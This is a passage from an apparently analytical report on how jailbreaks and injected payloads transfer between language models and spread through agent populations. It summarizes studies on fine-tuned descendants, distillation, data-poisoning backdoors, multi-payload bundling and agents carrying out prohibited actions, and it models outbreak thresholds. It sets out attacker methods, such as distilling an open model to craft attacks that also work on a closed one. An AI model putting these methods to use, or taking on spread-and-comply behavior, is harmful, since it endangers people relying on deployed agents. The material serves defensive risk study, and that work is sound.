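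If the rates hold up, resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In the competition rerun, prompt injections succeeded far less often against Gemini 3 Pro (16%) than against Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%). But these jailbreaks succeeded more often against Gemini 3 Pro (47.5%, compared with 36.2%). A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in an email without changing how it responds to a disguised request from its user. This is another reason to treat jailbreak rates as only a rough guide to how far a payload could spread.

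### Optimized suffixes and images

Earlier work on optimized inputs focused on suffixes, which are strings of characters found by a search and added to the end of a request. Zou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. This suggested that anyone with an open model could produce attacks on closed ones.

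Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) disputed the general claim in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Some models, especially those trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, resisted even suffixes optimized directly on them.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found even less transfer with images, in a study of more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. Images optimized against particular models worked on those models but had little or no effect on others, except nearly identical versions of the same model.

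More recent work complicates both findings. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-box Vision-Language Models*, Hu and colleagues (2025) altered images so that commercial models from several companies misread their content. Optimized images can therefore transfer for some purposes, but misreading a picture is different from following an instruction, so this isn't evidence that an image could carry a payload from agent to agent. For text, the results of Wu and colleagues suggest broader transfer than Meade and colleagues found, though Wu's team started with prompts that already worked fairly often without optimization.

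### Why plain-language attacks may transfer better

An attacker with access to a model's weights can search for inputs that exploit any quirk of those weights. The search may find a string of characters that looks meaningless to a person but makes the model more likely to comply because of details that no other model shares. A misleading story in ordinary English works through its meaning, which other models also respond to, so a story that works on one model has a fair chance of working on another.

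The two versions in *JailBound* fit this explanation. The version built for success did better on the source model (72% compared with 48%) but worse on all 45 targets. Wu and colleagues suggest that it was overfitted, or tuned too closely to the source model. This evidence depends on the same questionable figures as the transfer rates.

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal numbers that four open models produce after reading a prompt. In the three Llama models, harmless and harmful requests formed clearly separate groups. Successful jailbreaks moved a harmful request toward the harmless group, usually further than failed ones did.

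On Llama-2-7B, the original harmful requests were on average 85 units from the center of the harmless group. Successful suffix attacks were 46 units away, and successful plain-language attacks, which another language model wrote without access to the target's internals, were 29 units away. The plain-language attacks were also closer than the suffix attacks in the other three models. One interpretation is that plain-language attacks make a request look thoroughly harmless, while a suffix fitted to one model moves the request just far enough for that model to comply. Another model with a different threshold for refusing would then still refuse.

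But readable wording alone may not be enough to make an attack transfer. Lin and colleagues also tested a method that uses the target model's internals to choose fluent text. On Llama-2-7B, its successful attacks were 46 units from the harmless center, about the same as the suffixes. Fitting an attack to one model may therefore make it less likely to transfer than strange characters do. These distances describe each model separately, so they are only indirect evidence for this explanation.

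The rates in the table below should not be used to rank attack types, because the studies differ in their models, dates and definitions of success. Competition participants could also refine their wording on several models, while an automated search usually had only one. A fair comparison would test both kinds of attack on the same targets with the same judge.

| Study | Attack type | Source | Target | Rate | What counted as success |
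|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Prompt injection | Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 14 other models | 44–81% | Harmful action, in most scenarios also hidden from the user |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Prompt injection | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150 attacks) | 14 other models | 12–69% | Same |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Prompt injection | Qwen3 VL (276 attacks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | Same |
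| Dziemian and colleagues | Prompt injection | 13 models together (2,679 attacks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | Same |
| Wu and colleagues | Disguised request, then optimized | Qwen2.5-14B (169 prompts, two versions) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% of all attacks, including those that failed on the source | Automated judge rated the answer unsafe |
| Wu and colleagues | Disguised request, then optimized | Qwen2.5-14B (169 prompts, two versions) | 36 open models | 24–68% of all attacks | Same |
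| Meade and colleagues | Optimized suffix | Open models | Other open models | Inconsistent | Unsafe answer |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Optimized image | Open vision-language models | Other open vision-language models | Little or none, except between near-identical models | Harmful answer |

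## How shared base models, distillation and training data raise transfer

A shared base model, distillation and common training data can each give models with different names the same weaknesses. The evidence is strongest for fine-tuned copies of one base model, because researchers have made such copies themselves and tested attacks on them.

### Fine-tuned copies of one base model

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, started from eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. They produced 40 descendants by fine-tuning each parent model separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. They then used 100 harmful requests to search for jailbreaks on each parent, and tried the resulting prompts on its descendants.

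All eight parents had been through safety training, and fine-tuning did not undo it. Without a jailbreak, both parents and descendants refused nearly all the harmful requests. This matters because fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and attacks would then succeed on descendants whether or not they had inherited their parents' vulnerabilities.

With a standard search, 9% to 40% of prompts worked on both the parent and a descendant, depending on the parent. With an attack that Tan and colleagues designed to transfer, the range was 63% to 89%. Both ranges are percentages of all prompts, including those that failed on the parent. The transfer rate as defined here equals each figure divided by the share of prompts that worked on the parent.

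| Parent | Standard attack: worked on parent | Worked on parent and descendant | Transfer rate | Attack designed to transfer: worked on parent | Worked on parent and descendant | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24% | 54% | 87% | 70% | 80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9% | 39% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12% | 36% | 96% | 76% | 79% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17% | 40% | 100% | 89% | 89% |
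| Qwen 7B | 48% | 18% | 37% | 92% | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 56% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24% | 38% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 40% | 55% | 99% | 86% | 86% |

The average transfer rate is about 44% for the standard attack and 80% for the other. These rates are approximate because Tan and colleagues report success on the parent models separately, and those results may not come from exactly the same prompts. Some rates also depend on few successes. For example, only 24 standard prompts worked on Llama 2 13B, so its rate of 39% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

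The researchers also ran the standard search directly on the descendants, where it succeeded for 30% to 70% of requests. An attacker who can download the parent but has no access to the descendant therefore succeeds between a third and a little over half as often as one who has the descendant's weights.

Jailbreaks found on a descendant's own parent consistently transferred better than jailbreaks found on other parents. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues ran the standard search on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B (a fine-tuned Llama 2) together, then tried the prompts on all 40 descendants. The prompts succeeded 40% of the time on descendants of Llama 2 7B and an average of 9% of the time on descendants of the other seven parents.

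The lowest rate, 0.6%, was for descendants of Llama 2 13B. Meta trained this model on the same data as Llama 2 7B, but it has its own weights. Its descendants are still vulnerable to such attacks, since a direct search succeeded for 30% of requests. For optimized suffixes, inherited weights seem to matter far more than a shared developer or shared data.

A shared parent also helps the attack designed to transfer, but this attack depends on it less. When Tan and colleagues developed the attack on one parent and tried it on descendants of another, many combinations still had success rates above 60%. These tests covered only descendants fine-tuned on one of the general instruction sets.

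### How long the inherited weakness lasts

Companies often train a fine-tuned model further or compress it before release. Tan and colleagues tested several such steps on descendants of all eight parents, using the attack designed to transfer. Training the models further to produce answers that people prefer lowered the attack's average success rate from 75% to 67%. Compressing the weights made almost no difference.

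Larger models also inherited weaknesses. The success rate was 52% to 64% for models fine-tuned from two Llama models with 70 billion weights each. The researchers used a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small number of new ones. They caution that full fine-tuning at this size might give different results.

The main experiments used light fine-tuning, a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples that took about 45 minutes for most models. More passes or larger adjustments made little difference in a test on one descendant. A company that trains its model for weeks, partly on its own safety data, may still remove more of the inherited weakness, so the rates in the table could be too high for commercial products.

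In an outbreak, a payload moves from one descendant of a base model to another, rather than from the parent to a descendant. Tan and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with five descendants of Llama 2 7B. They developed the attack on each one and tried it on the other four, and it had moderate success on all of them. An attacker may therefore be able to develop a payload on one company's product and use it on another's if both companies started from the same open model.

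Keeping the parent model's name secret gives little protection. Some companies announce which open model they started from, and Tan and colleagues cite research that identified a model's parent with more than 90% accuracy just by sending the model questions.

In the office example with ten vendors, a payload that works on only one vendor's agents gives s = 0.1 and, with five exposures, R = 0.5. Suppose four of the vendors, including that one, fine-tuned the same parent model. If the payload transfers to the other three vendors' agents at the standard attack's average of 44%, and to no other vendor's agents, s is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.23 and R is about 1.2. At 80%, s is 0.34 and R is 1.7. A shared parent model can therefore turn an outbreak that dies out into one that grows, although jailbreak rates are only a rough proxy for the first stage of infection.

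A defense in the same study might protect a descendant from attacks that transfer from its relatives. Before fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues secretly rearranged the parent's weights in a way that leaves all its answers unchanged. The success rate of the attack designed to transfer then fell from 63–89% to 16–34%. The models seemed just as useful. One solved 29% of a set of mathematics problems, while its unprotected counterpart solved 28%.

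This result is hard to explain. The rearranged parent gives the same answers as the original, so every jailbreak that works on the original must also work on it. The protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning an ordinary parent on the same examples left most jailbreaks working. Until another team repeats the experiment, the evidence is too weak to count models protected this way as independent.

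### Models that represent prompts similarly

Angell and colleagues tested whether the same jailbreaks work on models with similar representations, which are the lists of internal numbers a model produces after reading a prompt.

Angell and colleagues compare which prompts lie close together in each model. The numbers from two models can't be compared directly, because the lists may differ in length and the same position can mean different things. The table shows a made-up example with five prompts and the nearest neighbor of each.

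| Prompt | Nearest neighbor in model A | Nearest neighbor in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Capital of Peru | River in Paris | River in Paris |
| River in Paris | Capital of Peru | Poem about Paris |
| Poem about Paris | River in Paris | Soup recipe |

Each model has five links, each from a prompt to its neighbor. The two models share three of the seven distinct links, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Similarity ranges from 0, when the models share no links, to 1, when they share all of them.

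The real measurement used 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbors of each. A similarity of 0.28 means two models share about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbors on average, and 0.42 means they share about 59. If the two arrangements were unrelated, the models would share about one.

Angell and colleagues applied this measure to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. They also tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, combining 33 methods with 313 harmful requests, and collected ten answers per prompt, or about two million in total. The 20 models form 380 source-target pairs, but they averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which leaves 190 results.

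For each pair, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. Strength is the average score that an automated judge gave the ten answers. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

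Prediction was never poor for highly similar models, while for dissimilar models it ranged from poor to good. High similarity is therefore a warning sign, but low similarity doesn't show that two models are independent.

AUROC can help a defender guess which payloads will transfer, but it doesn't measure the share that will, so it can't be used to calculate R. If only 100 of the 10,329 prompts work on a target, but these are the 100 strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 even though 99% of the prompts fail.

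The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, and Angell and colleagues conclude that it gets stronger as models grow. The evidence for this trend is thin, because only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-weight versions of Llama.

These results are correlations. Models with similar representations often have the same developer, similar training data and similar safety training, and any of these could explain why the same jailbreaks work on them.

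### Distillation between model families

To test whether similarity itself affects transfer, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make pairs of models more similar. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B. Each teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions. The researchers added about 5,000 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data so that it would keep its safety training. No student saw its teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

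Similarity between Gemma and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher, both in the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and among new attacks the researchers optimized on the students.

An attacker could train an open model on a closed model's answers to harmless questions, then use the open model's weights to search for attacks that might also work on the closed model. The closed model's developer would see only ordinary questions until the attacker sent the finished attack.

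This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed similarity themselves. But the result could also come from how they measured transfer. They counted only prompts above a certain strength on the student, and training changes which prompts those are. Suppose 1,000 prompts are strong enough before distillation and 300 of them work on the teacher, a rate of 30%. If the extra refusals make the student harder to jailbreak, perhaps only 500 prompts remain, mostly those that work on many models, and 200 of them work on the teacher. The rate is now 40%, even if the student has not become more like its teacher.

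This concern is realistic because attacks on the most resistant models transferred best in the Gray Swan results. Testing the same prompts on a third model that played no part in the training would help separate the explanations. If the transfer rate rose just as much on that model, the cause would be the student's resistance, not its similarity to the teacher.

The results also cover only transfer from student to teacher. An outbreak could equally move from a teacher to its student, or between two students of the same teacher. If similarity explains the results, transfer should rise in these cases too, though perhaps by a different amount.

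The researchers also tried distillation within a family, using Llama models with 8 and 3 billion weights, and it had almost no effect on similarity. They suggest that distillation can make two models only so similar, and that models in the same family may already be close to that limit. Developers often train a family's smaller models on a larger one's outputs, or on the same data. If so, distillation matters most when it connects families that a defender would otherwise treat as separate.

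Such connections also exist outside the laboratory. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on answers from its R1 model. These models descend from Qwen or Llama through their weights and from R1 through their training data, so a list with one parent per model would leave out one of the two. DeepSeek published this information, but for closed models, outsiders usually have to rely on what the developer discloses.

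### Similar weaknesses within a family

Models in the same family often have different weights but share a developer, much of their data and their safety training. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for common weaknesses among 12 models. Another language model tried to lead each target toward a harmful answer over several messages, using five styles of conversation, such as asking for information or working through a problem. The researchers measured the attacks' success for each style and for ten types of harm, producing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses.

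The Gemini models tested (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash) had almost identical vulnerability profiles, with correlations above 0.9 for most combinations of style and harm. Profiles differed more between companies. DeepSeek's chat model was most vulnerable to the problem-solving style, which succeeded 84% of the time. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to requests for information, which succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 68% for problem-solving.

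Two models with a high correlation have the same relative weak points, but one can still be more vulnerable than the other. If three styles succeed 20%, 30% and 40% of the time on one model and 50%, 60% and 70% on another, the correlation is perfect. The attacking model also adapted each conversation to the target's replies, so the study doesn't test whether a fixed text that works on one Gemini model also works on another. A payload that copies itself word for word would need that kind of transfer, which is harder to achieve.

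Nihal and colleagues attribute the similarity within families to shared architecture, or how a model's parts are arranged. But they compared finished models, so the cause could equally be shared training data, safety training or a shared base model. All 12 models are also several generations old.

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, suffixes optimized on the 7B Llama 2 model almost never worked on descendants of the 13B model. But model family may predict the spread of plain-language payloads better than this result suggests. Plain-language attacks may depend less on one set of weights than suffixes do, and a style of conversation may exploit habits that a developer trains into the whole family.

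### Common training data

Of the three routes, shared training data has the least direct evidence that it raises transfer, at least for weaknesses that nobody planted. Comparing existing models can't isolate the effect of data, because models with similar data are usually similar in other ways too.

A cleaner test would train several small models of the same design from scratch, vary how much their training data overlaps, and measure how well attacks transfer between them. If transfer rose steadily with overlap, defenders could treat shared data as a warning sign that attacks may transfer, just as they can with a shared base model.

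Overlap in training data may matter less than expected. Angell and colleagues draw on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models come to represent the world in similar ways even if developers train them on different data and for different purposes. If that is true, two models with no training text in common could still share weaknesses, and keeping datasets separate would give limited protection.

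The evidence is better for weaknesses that somebody plants. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the text a developer will use for training. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might answer normally until a message contains the word "marigold", and then produce nonsense.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models from scratch on poisoned data. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the datasets grew with the models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

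Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed roughly the same across datasets of different sizes. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of the data that an attacker had to control fell by a similar factor. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

This evidence is experimental, because the researchers chose which documents went into the data. Each model learned its backdoor during its own training, which shows how models can acquire a planted weakness without a common parent. If several companies collect the same poisoned web pages, each could train the same backdoor into its model. A payload that contains the trigger might then work on all of them, regardless of how often other attacks transfer between them.

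Several things could prevent this in practice. Developers filter and deduplicate their data, which may remove the poisoned pages, and later safety training may weaken a backdoor that gets through. The largest model in the study is also small compared with today's leading ones. Finally, a backdoor has to do something useful for the attacker. Making an agent obey any text containing the trigger would help a payload spread, but making it write nonsense would stop the spread.

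Measurements are also less likely to reveal planted weaknesses than ordinary ones. A transfer matrix covers only known attacks, so a backdoor doesn't appear in it until somebody discovers the trigger. Two models could have a measured transfer rate close to zero and still share a backdoor that works every time. But a planted weakness has a specific source, so once somebody finds the poisoned documents, every developer can search for them and leave them out of the next model's training data.

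Filtering training data is harder if a model wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A filter that looks for suspicious words would find nothing in these lists. Student models trained on them still came to prefer owls, but only if teacher and student started from the same or a closely matched base model.

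This route works only between models with matching base models, whereas the distillation in Angell and colleagues' experiments raised transfer between different families. Those students learned from thousands of ordinary answers, which carry far more information about how the teacher responds to language than lists of numbers do. Passing on a liking for owls also doesn't show that a vulnerability can be passed on. Researchers could test this by giving a teacher a known weakness to one harmless payload, training students on its number lists, and trying the payload on the students.

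## Calculating the reproduction number from transfer rates

In the simplest case, the reproduction number is R = k × s, where a single susceptible fraction s applies to the whole population. If agents run models from several families, s becomes an average over those families, and a transfer matrix can provide the values to average. How to combine them depends on whether the payload stays the same as it spreads or each infected agent writes its own version.

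Suppose half of a large population of agents run models from family A and half run models from family B. Each infected agent exposes 2.5 others on average, picked at random, and researchers have measured these transfer rates:

| Payload found on | Works on A | Works on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.5 |

Family A is more resistant. Payloads found on A work well on both families, while those found on B almost never work on A. Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern between resistant and weak models. The rates within a family are below 1 because an attack that worked once can fail the next time. The example also assumes that the rates cover all three stages of infection, which few published rates do.

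### A payload that travels unchanged

Some payloads reach every agent in the same form. In two of the three routes that Zhang and colleagues tested, an infected agent shares a link or recommends an add-on, and the next agent loads the original text from that link or add-on. In the main experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an outside service run by the attacker puts a fresh copy of the payload into each new document.

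The sender's model then makes no difference, because every recipient reads the same text. If family i receives a share p_i of all exposures and the payload infects its members with probability a_i, then

R = k × Σ p_i a_i,

where Σ means adding up the products for all families. For a payload found on family A, the a_i are the first row of the table, and R = 2.5 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 1.63. For a payload found on B, R = 2.5 × (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65. The first can cause an epidemic and the second dies out, although the agents and their contacts are the same. The payload from B would need more than 3.8 exposures per infected agent to keep spreading, and the one from A only about 1.5.

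The shares p_i are shares of exposures, which may differ from shares of agents. If B agents make up half the population but receive 80% of the messages, R for the payload from B rises to 2.5 × (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.01, just above the threshold. Each row of the matrix is an average over many payloads, so the best payload found on B could have an R much higher than 0.65, even with equal exposure shares.

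### A payload that each host rewrites

Agents often paraphrase what they pass on. In the third route Zhang and colleagues tested, the infected agent writes out the payload itself, and the text degrades along the chain. The sender's model matters in this route because it determines what the next agent reads.

The simplest assumption is that a rewritten payload behaves like a typical attack found on its current host, meaning the infected agent that is passing it on. A payload from an A agent then has the rates in the first row of the matrix, and a payload from a B agent has those in the second row, wherever the outbreak began. Multiplying each rate by 2.5 exposures and by the recipient family's share of 0.5 gives the average number of new infections:

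| Infected agent runs on | New infections on A | New infections on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.63 |
| B | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.65 |

Epidemiologists call this a next-generation matrix. It lists how many infections of each type an infected individual of each type causes. In 1990, Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz set out the general method for diseases that spread differently in different groups of people.

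There are now two totals, one above the threshold and one below it. To find out which way the outbreak goes, start with 100 infected A agents and apply the matrix again and again, assuming that the population is so large that few exposures reach agents already infected:

| Generation | Infected on A | Infected on B | Total | Compared with previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
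| 1 | 75 | 88 | 163 | × 1.63 |
| 2 | 58 | 120 | 179 | × 1.10 |
| 3 | 47 | 126 | 173 | × 0.97 |
| 5 | 32 | 108 | 140 | × 0.89 |
| 10 | 13 | 52 | 65 | × 0.85 |

The outbreak grows for two generations and then shrinks. Infections spread easily from A to B but rarely from B to A, so B agents, whose versions of the payload are weak, gradually become the majority of those infected. The mix settles at about 20% A and 80% B, and from then on each generation is 0.85 times the size of the one before. This factor is R, and it equals the average of the two totals, weighted by the settled mix: 0.2 × 1.63 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.85.

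In mathematical terms, R is k times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries p_i T(j to i), where T(j to i) is the transfer rate from family j to family i. The largest eigenvalue is the factor by which repeated multiplication by the matrix eventually scales the total. For two families, call the same-family entries of the next-generation matrix a and d and the cross-family entries b and c. Then

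R = ½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)],

which here is ½ × [1.375 + √0.103] = 0.85.

An outbreak below the threshold can still be sizable. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) gives a formula for the average total size of an outbreak that dies out. In the example, counting the first infection, this average is about 17 infections if the outbreak starts with one A agent and about four if it starts with one B agent. A researcher who stopped an experiment after one or two steps could easily mistake the larger outbreak for the start of an epidemic.

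### Why averaging the matrix goes wrong

It is tempting to average all four transfer rates, which gives 0.455, and multiply by 2.5. The result is 1.14, which doesn't match any of the three cases:

| Payload | R with 2.5 exposures | Exposures needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, found on A | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| Unchanged, found on B | 0.65 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten by each host | 0.85 | 2.9 |
| Average of the whole matrix | 1.14 | 2.2 |

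The average is on the wrong side of the threshold for the rewritten payload. It would be correct if half of the infected agents were always on A, but A's share falls to a fifth. The average is also wrong for the unchanged payload from B, and it makes the unchanged payload from A look much milder than it is.

The opposite mistake is to look at each family separately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* illustrates this with invented numbers for two classes of agent, one well connected and one more isolated. An infected agent causes 0.75 new infections within the first class and 0.45 within the second, so both classes look safe on their own. But each class also infects the other, at 0.40 infections per agent in one direction and 0.55 in the other, which raises R for the whole system to 1.09. In this example, isolating messages, checking imported files and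 cleaning agents faster would reduce R to 0.38.

The paper also derives a quick test for cases where both same-class numbers, a and d, are below 1. The outbreak then grows only if bc > (1 − a)(1 − d), where b and c are the cross-class numbers. In the A and B example, bc is 0.875 × 0.025 = 0.022 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.094, so the outbreak dies out.

A single low transfer rate can determine whether the payload crosses the threshold. If the transfer rate from B to A were 9% instead of 2%, the rewritten payload would just cross it. One success in 50 attempts gives an estimate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 11%. Researchers who want to rule out an epidemic therefore need many more trials in the direction where transfer is rare than in the direction where it is common.

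### Between copying and rewriting

The assumption about rewritten payloads could be wrong in either direction. A transfer matrix contains attacks that somebody searched for and found to work. An agent that paraphrases a payload hasn't tested its version, so the copy may be weaker than a typical attack found on that model. But a paraphrase usually keeps part of the original, so a payload from A that a B agent rewrites may still have some of what made it effective against A.

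*Share-Borne AI Virus* presents evidence that an attack can weaken as it spreads. In its populations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents, 98% picked up the attacker's goal, but only 71% kept enough of the instructions to spread it further. The agents often remembered the goal but reworded the part about passing it on.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a message can also change a great deal and keep spreading. In the experiments, agents met in pairs along chains of up to ten steps, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. The messages promoted an ideology, such as rights for AI systems or the dominance of one country, and included a request to spread it. Some messages lost most of their ideology but still infected new agents as often as before. One that began as a call for AI rights ended as a custom of treating the next agent as real. The researchers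 observed that the wording often drifted toward what the agents found more palatable.

That drift somewhat supports the assumption, because it suggests that a payload adapts to its hosts. But the researchers counted agents as infected if their files contained anything likely to be passed on, however little of the original remained. An attacker who needs a specific action from each agent would lose control of the payload long before it stopped spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues also expect an ideology to survive less well among more varied agents.

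Their automated search for better messages got around the drift by having each agent copy at least part of the text word for word. Real payloads may therefore fall between the two cases. Suppose a payload comes from A, and each host in the A and B example copies it exactly with probability f and otherwise writes its own version, with the strength of a typical attack found on its model. R is 0.85 if f is 0 and 1.63 if f is 1. It reaches 1.20 when f is 0.5 and passes 1 when f is about 0.25, so the outbreak can grow even when most hosts write their own version.

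### Attackers with several payloads

An attacker can put several payloads in one message, so the recipient becomes infected if any of them works. If five payloads each work independently with probability 0.2, at least one works in 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of cases. With 2.5 exposures, R rises from 0.5 for one payload to 1.68 for five.

Independence is a strong assumption. The table shows four ways in which five payloads could each have a success rate of 20%:

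| Which agents the payloads work on | Agents infected by at least one | R with 2.5 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Each works on a different fifth of agents | 100% | 2.5 |
| Successes are independent | 67% | 1.68 |
| Half of agents resist all five; each payload works on the others 40% of the time | 46% | 1.15 |
| All five work on the same fifth of agents | 20% | 0.5 |

Wu and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the chance that at least one of many agents starts to misbehave on its own. They warn that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. Payloads found by the same method on the same model probably cluster too, much as the repeated attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol did. The lower rows of the table are therefore probably more realistic for an attacker who simply collects whatever works.

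A careful attacker would aim for the first row by finding one payload for each model family. Five equally common families with no transfer between them would limit any single payload to 20% of agents, but would offer no protection against a message that carries all five payloads. A study of single payloads can therefore make a mixed population look safer than it is.

In the A and B example, an attacker can raise R above 1 by combining payloads that would each leave it below 1 alone. One payload found on B gives R = 0.65. Two that succeed independently give 0.99, and three give 1.17. If the payloads always succeed or fail together, R stays at 0.65 however many the attacker adds. Adding one independent payload found on B to one found on A raises R from 1.63 to 1.82.

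These figures hold only if each infected agent passes on the whole set of payloads. If it passes on only the payload that infected it, each payload spreads as a separate outbreak with its own R, and starting with several only gives the attacker more chances to begin an outbreak. Paraphrasing can also damage a longer message more easily, and a filter that recognizes one payload may block all of them.

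### Agents that mostly contact others on the same model

Random mixing is unlikely in practice. A company may buy one model for all its agents, which then exchange most of their messages with each other. The next-generation matrix can include this if each family of senders has its own contact shares instead of the common p_i. The table shows R for the A and B example when agents have 50% (random mixing), 80% or 90% of their contacts within their own family.

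| Payload | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, found on A | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.66 |
| Unchanged, found on B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Rewritten by each host | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.35 |

The reproduction number hardly changes for the payload from A, because that payload works about equally well on both families. It rises most for the payload from B. With random mixing, half of that payload's exposures land on A agents, which almost always resist it. When B agents mainly contact each other, fewer exposures land on A agents, so their resistance no longer protects the B agents. The reproduction number also rises for the rewritten payload, because A agents now pass their stronger versions mainly to other A agents.

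The outbreak from B would mostly stay within B, so clustering makes an epidemic more likely but limits how far it can spread. For a defender, the mix of models that matters is the mix among agents that exchange messages, so a market split evenly between ten models offers little protection to an office that uses only one of them.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested only the extreme case, populations with a single model. In its larger simulations, which had 30 agents each, agents infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, so the result corresponds to the same-family entries in a matrix of transfer rates and doesn't measure transfer between families.

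An average number of exposures can hide large differences between agents. In their simulations, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their simulation. If the busiest agents in a mixed population also run the most vulnerable model, R will be higher than a calculation with one value of k suggests. The matrix can account for this if it lists busy and quiet agents on the same model as separate types.

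### How close published work comes

No published study appears to connect measured attack transfer between model families to an epidemic threshold. The A and B calculation therefore uses invented rates for illustration, though its parts are standard.

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) comes closest in form, with a matrix measured on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it covers the spread of reasoning preferences, such as for step-by-step answers, rather than attacks. In each pairing, one model judged the other's answers for 20 rounds, and the judged model shifted toward the strategies that won. The entries between models were 0.12 to 0.19, and the largest eigenvalue was 1.30, which Liu interprets as a cascade.

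But Liu sets each model's influence on itself to 1, so any positive influence between models pushes the eigenvalue above 1, as Liu acknowledges. Even judges that flipped a coin produced an eigenvalue of about 1.19. A reproduction number counts only new infections, so the self-influence should be left out, which lowers Liu's eigenvalue to 0.30. The result still isn't a reproduction number, because the matrix entries measure how much preferences shift rather than count agents.

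Wu and colleagues define the right matrix but lack the measurements to fill it. Each entry is the rate at which an infected agent of one type exposes agents of another type, divided by the rate at which it recovers, times the chance that an exposed agent adopts the unsafe behavior. Dividing the exposure rate by the recovery rate gives the number of exposures before recovery, so their formula agrees with the one used here but also allows for families that recover at different speeds. If B agents in the example stayed infected twice as long, each would infect 1.25 other B agents, and even the rewritten payload would cause an epidemic.

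The experiment by Wu and colleagues resembles one row of a transfer matrix because it tested transfer from one source model to several others. A modified Qwen model wrote 20 histories of an agent about to do something prohibited, and the researchers told other models to continue each one. Across the four model setups in the main comparison, the agent carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The test didn't measure whether the agents would pass the behavior on. Wu and colleagues note that measuring contact rates, recovery rates and R still requires experiments on groups of interacting agents.

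## Counting the effective number of independent models

A transfer matrix for ten models has 90 entries between different models, and a defender will rarely have all of them. Besides the exposures, a rough estimate needs only the number of models the agents run on and how often a payload found on one model works on another.

### Why extra models help less and less

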